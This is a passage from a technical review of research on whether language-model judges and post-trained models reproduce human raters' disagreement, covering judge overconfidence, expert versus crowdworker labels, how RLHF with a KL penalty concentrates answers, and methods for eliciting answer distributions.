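The case against reasoning models is slightly weaker than it looks, because the subset contains only disputed items and so favors any model whose percentages stay near the middle. On the random items, where raters mostly agree, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. They also showed no significant disadvantage in variance correlation, which measures whether a model predicts more disagreement on the items where raters disagree more. Perhaps they just give more extreme percentages, which are closer to the human shares when raters agree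 and further from them when raters split. That is still a serious fault in a judge that is supposed to flag disputes, but it doesn't show that reasoning models are worse at telling a disputed item from a clear one.

Larger models were much better at naming the majority's answer, but only somewhat better at predicting splits. Performance on the majority label rose with size in 26 of 30 setups, variance correlation in 22, and accuracy on the badly split items in 17. On negative emotion, larger models were worse at predicting disagreement on the random items. The five example items usually helped on hate speech, but on chatbot preferences they made the predicted shares worse in every comparison.

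Predicting chatbot preferences is the task closest to how language-model judges are usually used, and one of the two on which the models predicted disagreement least well. Without examples, the chat models with chain-of-thought reached an average variance correlation of 0.18 on this task (about 3% of the variation), compared with 0.36 on hate speech.

The small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, each have under half a billion parameters and were trained on thousands of items with several human labels apiece. They beat the best large model on all the emotion sets and on the random hate-speech items, where DeBERTa's variance correlation was 0.55 against the large model's 0.46. ModernBERT also had the smallest error in the table on split chatbot preferences, but that result deserves less credit. Its variance correlation on the random preference pairs was 0.003, and a model that answered close to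 50% for every pair would also combine a low error on split pairs with a correlation near zero.

### Picking a winner when raters split

Most judges that compare two responses can only pick a winner or declare a tie, so they can't report a 60/40 split. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a judge picked a winner, using the prompt from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard and two human preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

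| How the human raters voted | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred different responses | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred different responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could withhold a verdict, since it picked a winner far less often when raters saw little difference between the responses. Disagreement among raters had no such effect on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the rate of picking a winner fell seven points when raters disagreed, but it did not fall on the pairs that divided them most strongly.

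Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal judge would call a tie when raters disagree about which of two replies is better, but this is disputable. If three raters strongly prefer one reply and the fourth strongly prefers the other, no rater thinks the two are equally good, and a judge can defensibly pick the majority's choice. However, that verdict looks the same as a verdict on a unanimous pair, so someone who has only the verdicts cannot tell which pairs are contested.

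The judge also regularly favored one side in some disputes. When raters disagreed over whether a chatbot should have answered a risky request, the reply that complied won 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, and those that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22%. For vague requests, a judge that scored single responses gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked what the user meant. People reasonably differ on all of these policies, but a developer whose model follows the less favored one will tend to score lower on such items.

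Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge to score chatbots on real users' requests. They read the 50 requests that their own model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, one chatbot had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another chatbot's response in five of them. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates for current ones may well differ.

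### Steady verdicts on disputed texts

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, all now old, on 10,753 tweets. Five trained annotators had labeled each tweet offensive or inoffensive. The six proprietary models agreed with the annotators 88.3% of the time on unanimous tweets. They agreed with the majority 71.9% of the time when one annotator dissented and 57.4% of the time when the annotators split three to two.

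This fall is less serious than it looks, because when five annotators split three to two on a tweet, only 60% of them match the majority. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports a milder version of the pattern in ratings of conversation turns, which also had five human labels each.

In that 2026 paper, agreement among people fell from 0.69 on turns with a clear majority to 0.47 on turns with only a plurality. The judge's agreement with the most common human label fell less, from 0.38 to 0.34 on a rating scale and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a yes-or-no question.

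The better evidence of overconfidence is that the models rarely changed their answers. Lu and colleagues asked them about each tweet at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Even on tweets where the human raters split three to two, the models' answers agreed across settings with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

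The average of a model's five answers can be treated as its estimate of the share of people who find the tweet offensive. On the three-to-two tweets, GPT-4o's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.193. A model that gave the same answer all five times and matched the majority as often as GPT-4o did would score 0.240, and a constant estimate of 50% would score 0.01. Over the whole dataset, where many tweets are clear-cut, the constant estimate has an error of 0.135. Of the 11 models with published figures, only GPT-4o (0.114) and Claude 3.5 (0.131) have lower errors.

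The firm verdicts also leaned toward "offensive." When three of five annotators found a tweet inoffensive, the models' labels matched the majority only 46% of the time. A moderation system built on such a judge would remove many posts that most annotators would have left up.

These models gave their own verdicts rather than predicting other people's votes, but a developer who uses those verdicts as labels still gets steady labels.

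Newer models have the same weakness in labeling emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing from 28 labels. They then compared the entropy of each model's answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24, and raising the temperature did not take any model much above 0.22. Each comment had only three to five human raters, so the human entropies are rough and even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. But RoBERTa, the small 2019 model, reached 0.47 after training on the same collection of comments, so the disagreement can be predicted much better than the large models predicted it.

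The large models were also far from the raters on comments that all the raters labeled alike, so disagreement among raters does not explain all of the mismatch. Three of the four used "disapproval" and "annoyance" too often. The large models did best on emotions that come with telltale words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on approval and realization, which a reader has to infer from context.

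### Evidence that models notice disagreement

Asking several different models produces more useful variation than asking one model many times. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labeling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students, all following the same written rules. A typical task was to decide whether a passage was about taxes or gun control. They measured disagreement among the models by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes.

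In the seven studies where the students agreed more, the models' average impurity was 0.075 on texts that the students labeled unanimously and 0.250 on texts they disagreed about. That is roughly the difference between one model dissenting on every second text and two dissenting on every text. The rise was nearly the same in the other seven studies. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts the students disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models have trouble with the same ambiguities, and they recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts a person should check.

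The researchers also rewrote the rules for one task, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and several recent models came close to the new level. Vague instructions had evidently caused much of the disagreement. No rule will make people agree on whether a joke is funny, though, so these results are better evidence about disagreement caused by ambiguity than about disagreement caused by taste.

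Judges disagree with one another on matters of taste. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, and two judges picked the same winner 74% of the time on average. The judges mostly agreed on the responses' qualities but weighed them differently. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. Across the experiment, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of comparisons of individual qualities.

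Seven people showed the same pattern on 23 response pairs, 21 of which Cao and colleagues had selected because the models disagreed about them. The human sample is too small to show that panels of models split on the same pairs as panels of people, but it suggests that a developer who replaces a panel with one judge loses variation that several judges would have supplied.

Single models can also express doubt if the answer options allow it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. Each question offered two opposing answers and a third, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten recent models did the same task, and all ten chose the third option more often when the annotators split two to one than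 when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers.

Part of this pattern follows from the design. Because there were only three options, three different answers mean that one annotator chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", so the models may have recognized opinions that contain little about the question without predicting any disagreement. But the pattern also appears across questions, since the models agreed most with annotators on the five questions where annotators agreed most with each other.

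For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was that the model hedged where the annotator took a side. Those seven must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often than the annotators did overall, which is the opposite of the overconfidence in the tweet experiment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was taking the opposite side from the annotator. A reader can infer from a hedge that the question is hard, but not how many people would take each side.

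### When a judge seems to beat human raters

Earlier studies reported that, on disputed items, judges agree with the pooled human rating more than people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even if the judge has no skill. Suppose three people rate a summary of some code 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 matches their median, while any two of the people differ by at least two points. The researcher also selected this item because the people disagreed, so they were bound to look inconsistent on it.

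He and colleagues checked for a selection effect by putting one human rater in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same kind of apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo. They also compared each judge with a held-out human rater, whom they scored against the pooled ratings of the others. Across all items in three software engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies did worse than the held-out rater. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement.

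The evidence that models can beat people is stronger when the task is to estimate what a group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments, each marked toxic or not by at least 50 members of a given gender group. Models and a separate set of people estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. The GPT models tested were more accurate than a single human guesser, even one who belonged to the group. For women's opinions, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

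Matching a panel of four raters is a low bar, because small panels are unreliable. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers typically misses the true figure by about 24 points. A model that matches four raters is useful if the alternative is a panel of three, but it can't replace a panel of 50.

The percentage of people who answer yes to a yes-or-no question gives the full distribution of answers, so the finding is direct evidence about spread. A similar finding about average answers on a five-point scale would not be, because very different distributions can have the same average.

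Amin and colleagues also found limits to this advantage. On the DICES safety ratings, errors grew as the group became more specific, and they were generally larger for racial minorities than for white raters. People were better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Switching on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, especially for non-binary people. This may be because the models, in their written reasoning, drifted from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the rating guidelines.

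### Experts and crowdworkers

All these comparisons depend on whom the researchers hired as raters. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The groups preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs. Three recent open-weight judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

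The lean toward crowdworkers is small compared with the judges' other inconsistencies. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only one judge's required answer format, the judge agreed with its earlier verdicts on just 47% of a sample of 500. Such variation would look like spread in a set of verdicts, but it does not reflect differences among people.

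The gap was much larger, and in the other direction, for summaries of news articles. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model score 1,600 summaries from SummEval, an older dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary. Averaged over four qualities, including coherence and relevance, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

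Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. The experts' scores depended heavily on which program had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores varied more with the article being summarized and hardly at all with the program.

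The reason the two panels diverged is unknown. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so the difference may come more from procedure than from training. SummEval leaves the crowd ratings out of its own analysis because of doubts about their reliability. Narayanan's result comes from one dataset and one family of models. Within that family, a judge 64 times larger was no closer to the crowd. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

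## Why training after pre-training concentrates a model's answers

Post-trained models spread their answers much less than base models do, as Occhipinti and colleagues found on their rating tasks. Every post-trained model starts as a base model, so the narrowing must happen in the training that follows. Much of it follows mathematically from what each stage rewards. Pre-training, which produces the base model, rewards the model for covering every common answer, while much of the later training rewards it for giving whichever answer scores highest.

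### Predicting text and earning reward

Suppose many people have answered some question online, 60% of them with A and 40% with B. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. If it gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

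The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is exactly 0.6. A model that gave A a probability of 98% would incur almost no penalty when the answer in a text was A but a penalty of 3.9 when it was B, for an average of 1.58. A model that gave each answer 50% would do better, with an average of 0.69. The model learns the 60/40 split because giving a common answer very low probability greatly increases the average penalty.

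Training to maximize reward, by contrast, favors a single answer. If a model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, and the answers receive rewards r(A) and r(B), its average reward is q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B). This is a straight line in q, so if r(A) is even slightly higher than r(B), the best policy is to answer A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 51% of raters preferring one response and 49% the other. A reward model that captured this split perfectly would score the first response slightly higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximize the score would never give the second. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) calls this outcome distribution collapse and argues that plain reward maximization cannot avoid it.

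Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, usually comes before any reward training. It uses the same logarithmic penalty as pre-training, so it would preserve a 60/40 split if the examples contained one. But if each prompt has only one example answer, the penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability.

### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

Developers rarely maximize reward alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to preference labels, then train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as. The chatbot's answer probabilities π should maximize

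E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base), where KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y)).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, E is the average over the chatbot's answers, and π_base holds the starting model's probabilities. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the training pressure, because a larger β makes the penalty for moving away weaker. (Some papers, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.)

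The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

With two answers, this means that training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(β × gap), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). Moving a little probability from B to A raises the expected reward by the gap for each unit of probability moved. It also raises the penalty, per unit, by 1/β times the amount by which the log odds already exceed their starting value. The optimum is where these two increases are equal, so the log odds rise by β × gap.

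The raters' labels determine the size of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Developers usually fit reward models using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If raters prefer A by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5, so the fitted gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. The table shows the probability of A after training for three starting points.

| Probability of A before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
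|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |

From an even start, training on the same labels can leave a model giving the majority answer anywhere from 60% to 98% of the time, so the concentration depends on the training pressure as well as on the labels. At 98%, normalized entropy is 0.12, against 0.97 for the raters. The reward model's scores describe the raters' 60/40 split exactly, and the amplification happens afterward.

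Only the cell with an even start and β = 1 matches the raters for the right reason. In the second row, a base model that already gives the correct 60/40 split ends up at 69% even with β = 1, because the raters' preference is counted twice. Korbak and Perez show that training with the KL penalty amounts to Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so setting β = 10 is like counting one poll of the raters as ten independent polls that all came out 60/40.

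A β of 10 is not extreme. Xiao and colleagues used values equivalent to 1, 2 and 10 in experiments, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives an example equivalent to 1,000. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so values from different studies are not directly comparable. At β = 100, even a 51/49 preference would become 98/2. Any consistent tilt in the labels would be amplified in the same way, including one caused by raters' preference for familiar wording.

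A common explanation of the narrowing, given by Hu and colleagues, is that pre-training minimizes a divergence that spreads probability over everything people say, while RLHF minimizes a different one that concentrates it on one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this account is incomplete, because the distribution RLHF aims for can itself be concentrated. In the table's last column, a model that matched this target exactly would still answer A at least 94% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model, however strong the pressure, so an answer that was rare at the start stays rare even if raters like it just as much as a common one.

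The formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion. Developers often stop early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion without removing it. The formula also covers only the prompts used in training, and a judge may face questions unlike any of them. Only experiments can show whether the narrowing carries over to new questions.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

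Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with post-trained versions of the same models on SimBench. They grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers and measured how much post-training changed the score in each group. Where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and then became a loss. On a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so a 60/40 question is well within the range where post-training lowered scores.

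The correlation of −0.942 between human entropy and the gain describes averages over groups of questions. Individual questions varied much more. Hu and colleagues used the dataset, the model and the human entropy to predict the error on individual questions, but these three factors explained only about 17% of the variation.

They also divided the average effect of post-training into two parts. Post-trained models' answers had lower entropy than base models' answers, by 0.11 on average, and this lowered their scores by 1.74 points. All the other effects of post-training, probably including a better grasp of instructions, added 6.46 points. The net gain of 4.72 points explains how the best scorers on SimBench can be post-trained models even though post-training lowers scores on the most disputed questions.

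This comparison changed both the training and the way answers were measured, because SimBench uses letter probabilities for base models and written percentages for post-trained ones. When Hu and colleagues tried letter probabilities on post-trained models, the scores were far worse and often below zero. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from writing percentages and not from post-training. The loss on disputed questions is harder to explain this way, since it appeared even with the method that favors post-trained models. But written percentages could still be better on average and worse on evenly split questions.

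Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models give flat answers, which raises another doubt. Flat answers seem to match evenly split groups best, so they would also beat more concentrated answers on disputed questions, even if the base model had learned nothing about who disagrees. In SimBench, base models' errors did fall as the entropy of human answers rose. The results are therefore good evidence that post-trained models' answers are too concentrated on disputed questions, but much weaker evidence that base models have learned how people divide on them.

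*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) removed the difference in method by reading the probabilities of the answer options from both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of three models. It then measured their Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers, which is 0 for a perfect match. On GlobalOpinionQA, post-training raised the divergence from 0.094 to 0.270 for Google's Gemma 3, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The post-trained model did worse in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets. The exception was Llama 3.1 on a task about random draws from an urn, which involves no human opinions.

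Reading probabilities puts post-trained models at a disadvantage, so these figures probably overstate how much they have lost. The base models also had a weakness, since only about half their probability fell on valid answers before Sorensen and colleagues rescaled it. The two studies' methods are biased in opposite directions, but both studies found a loss where people disagree. The comparison by Sorensen and colleagues is arguably more relevant to judges, because a judge normally returns a verdict rather than a set of percentages.

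### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that reward training is only one of the stages that reduce variety in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage. They generated 16 replies to each prompt at each stage and measured how much the replies differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. One of the stages is direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but fits the chatbot to preference labels without a separate reward model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

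| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. How much variety a model loses by imitating examples therefore depends on who wrote them. Turning off the Think version's written reasoning did not restore its variety, so reasoning before answering does not cause the narrowness.

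RL-Zero's 93% may be consistent with the theory. Much of its training used tasks such as mathematics and code, where many different replies can earn full marks. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. A reward for agreeing with most raters on a contested question gives the two sides different scores, so RL-Zero's result does not show that such a reward would be harmless.

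A drop in the variety of wording and content also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower spread of opinion. Some of the variety the models lost came from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers to a set of short programming problems, the drop was 38% as large. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety, yet its replies still often contradicted one another. Similar replies can take opposite sides, but the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

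SimBench shows no consistent ranking of the stages either. Hu and colleagues scored OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, using written percentages both times. DPO lowered the score by 8 points at 7 billion parameters but raised it by 30 points at 13 billion and by 9 at 32 billion.

### Training a model toward one side

Released models go through so many kinds of training that it is hard to tell what narrowed their answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports a controlled experiment using CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects a person's attitude to uncertainty. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including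 individualism versus collectivism and deference to authority versus equal voice.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of each model toward each side, which makes twelve runs per model. They held back 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family, and ran three tests. In the first, they left values out of the prompt and counted how often the model chose the side it had been trained toward. In the second, they told the model to answer from one side and then, separately, from the other, and counted a question only if the model followed both instructions. In the third, they described one side and asked which action expressed it, and the model had to answer correctly for both sides. A model that picks the same action regardless of the prompt scores zero on the last two tests.

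The table shows Llama 3.1's results after supervised fine-tuning, and then after a repair described below. The researchers repeated the experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, training models toward the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans.

| Questions and stage | Chooses trained side by default | Follows both sides on request | Recognizes both sides' answers |
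|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval, before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| CDEval, after one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| CDEval, after recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Pew politics, before training | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| Pew politics, after one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| Pew politics, after recognition training | 90% | 66% | 64% |

The untrained model already took the liberal side on the Pew questions 82% of the time. The 50% figures result from averaging over opposite sides, so they do not show that the model was neutral.

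On CDEval, the models chose the trained side on 99% of questions about work and family, two topics the training questions did not cover. They also favored the trained side in written answers, although training had used only multiple choice. A language-model judge rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, and the average rose from 4.00 to 6.09. This is the best evidence that the narrowing can carry over to questions a judge has not seen in training.

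The loss of ability was much smaller in free text. When the prompt asked for the opposite side, the rating for following the instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which means the responses still favored the requested side. Some models that always picked the trained option in multiple choice could still argue for the other side in their own words. The 0.9% therefore overstates the model's overall loss, but judges usually have to choose from fixed options, where the loss was almost complete.

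### Unable or unwilling

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may not know which answer that side would give, or it may know and answer differently anyway. On CDEval, when a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed to recognize the other side's answer. Dierking and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned Llama models only on recognition questions, such as which of two actions expresses collectivism. This training never asked the models to adopt either side, but their ability to take the other side when instructed recovered from 0.9% to 95%. Without an instruction, they still gave the trained side's answer on 90% of questions.

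This fast recovery on topics absent from the training suggests that one-sided training had made the knowledge hard to reach without erasing it. But the recognition prompts and the instructions to take a side are worded very similarly, so the models may partly have learned to attend to that wording. The repair also had side effects. In seven of the twelve repaired models, the two answer letters together received less than 20% of the probability, and one model defaulted to the trained side on only 35% of questions.

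The Pew results also weaken the case for a link between recognizing a side's answer and giving it. One-sided training on politics raised recognition from 13% to 33%, while the ability to follow both sides fell from 46% to 31%. If lost recognition were the main reason models stop following instructions, the two should have fallen together. Recognition training improved both again, so it may help even where lost recognition was not the cause.

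### Training pressure and split labels

The RLHF experiments allow a rough check of the formula. With unanimous labels, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 5, on 69% at β = 20, and on 86% to 96% at every setting from 50 to 1,000. The ability to follow both sides also fell faster under higher pressure in multiple choice, but not in free text, where the models trained at the lowest settings ended up least able to take the other side. These results are less reliable than those for supervised fine-tuning, because the RLHF models put less than half of their probability on the answer letters on average, and each setting had only one run per dimension and side.

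Dierking and colleagues then introduced disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 1,000, the models trained with 25% of the labels reversed chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). The reward model had lost most of the minority's preferences before reinforcement learning began. Because each question had only one label, the reward model learned the majority's general rule. It gave the majority's side the higher score on at least 92% of the training questions, including most of those with reversed labels.

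With 55/45 labels, the models chose the majority's side on 70% of questions. Dierking and colleagues link this weaker shift to the tiny reward gaps, typically 0.01 or less. But at β = 1,000, a gap of 0.01 still multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The reward models preferred the majority's side on roughly two-thirds of questions, so the 70% may mostly reflect which side the reward models happened to favor. The measure records only which answer is more likely, so 70% across questions does not mean that a model was split 70/30 on any one of them.

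### A narrow default and a lost ability

The DPO experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini show that a model can have a narrow default and still keep its range of views. The default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every β tested. At β = 0.5, the model could still follow and recognize both sides on more than 80% of questions, but at β = 20 both figures fell below 25%.

Developers sometimes want the narrow default. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. After that, it should not suggest meat in proportion to the share of meat eaters in the population. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching a group's opinions more closely can be undesirable, for instance when the opinions are racist. A judge that enforces a website's own rule would treat identical comments differently if it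 varied its answers to mirror public disagreement.

A model trained to favor certain answers should still be able to give others. The recipe assistant is useful to a vegan only if it changes its suggestions when told, and a judge can stand in for different groups of raters only if it can apply their standards on request. The one-sided experiments exaggerate the danger of losing this ability, since no developer trains a chatbot on only one value. But Sorensen and colleagues found a milder loss in released models. They showed base and post-trained models some examples, often one person's earlier answers, and asked for the next one. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. On eight tests of general knowledge and skill in the same format, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of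 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The post-trained models could still learn from examples, but they were often worse at using them to predict answers that differ from person to person.

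## Asking a model for the whole distribution instead of one answer

The DPO experiments on GPT-4.1 mini showed that a model whose default answers cover a narrow range of opinion can still contain much information about how other people would answer. A developer can try to extract that information by asking for a distribution instead of a single answer. Researchers do this in four main ways, and the same model can appear very inaccurate under one and fairly accurate under another.

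### The coin test

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) began with a task where the prompt states the correct distribution. They told GPT-4 that a coin comes up heads with probability p and asked it to simulate a flip by writing H or T. If p is 70%, the model should assign a 70% probability to H as the next letter.

GPT-4's letter probabilities were far from p. Reading these probabilities is the cheapest of the four methods, because a single request yields a whole distribution, and most of the early poll studies used it. Besides the bias toward the letter A, it has practical problems. OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and if a model opens with "My answer is", the researcher reads the probabilities before the model reaches its answer.

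The usual fix for concentrated probabilities is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. On the invented comment from the first section, where people split 40/30/20/10, a T of 2 changes the judge's 90/8/2/0 to 69/21/10/0 and cuts the total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.29. Scaling also removed much of the error on the coin. But it cannot raise a probability of zero, and choosing T normally requires real human answers.

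Another method is to ask the same question in many separate conversations and count the replies. If each reply is a single letter and the temperature stays at 1, the counts approach the letter probabilities, so the developer pays for hundreds of requests and gets the same bias plus some sampling error. Repetition mainly helps when the provider hides the probabilities or the model writes a free-text answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows that the replies can be badly skewed even when the question isn't contested. In 200 separate requests for a random coin flip, the model answered heads 85% of the time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its replies, and when 42 was ruled out, it chose 37 in 52%. Models from five other families also disproportionately chose certain numbers.

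Separate requests share no memory, so earlier coin flips cannot influence the next one. A researcher can instead ask for 30 answers in one reply, such as a string of Hs and Ts, and count the letters. The share of Hs in GPT-4's sequences came close to p. But each letter can depend on the ones before it, and Meister and colleagues found that the probability of H changed from one position to the next. The process is more like composing a list with the right proportions than flipping a coin 30 times. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) objects to earlier tests for this reason, since answers from one reply cannot show whether a model can sample independently. The objection matters if a researcher wants 30 separate simulated raters, rather than only the share of each answer.

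Thirty letters also give only rough shares. When Meister and colleagues drew 30 random answers from each of the real human distributions, the draws were an average distance of 0.115 from those distributions. A model could get closer than that, since one that wrote twelve As, nine Bs, six Cs and three Ds would reproduce a 40/30/20/10 split exactly.

Finally, the researcher can ask for a verbalized distribution, which is a list of percentages such as A 25%, B 20%, C 45% and D 10%. GPT-4 did well on the coin this way, but it only had to copy p from the prompt. It is more telling that the letter probabilities were wrong even though the prompt included p. On a real contested question, the prompt doesn't include the shares, so the percentages are only as good as the model's information about people.

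### From coins to opinions

Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on real opinions, using five models that are now old. They took 100 divisive questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA. They also collected a dataset in which 346 people said how likely they were to read each of 26 books, from a total of 235 picked by The New York Times. Every prompt named a group, such as Democrats or the people of one country, and the models had to match that group's answers. The table gives the average total variation distance for three of the models.

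| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | – | 0.495 |
| Letter probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.273 | – | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Verbalized percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Uniform guess | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did much worse than a uniform guess when judged by its letter probabilities, but much better when judged by the percentages it wrote. A researcher who used only one of these methods could have published either conclusion, depending on which they chose.

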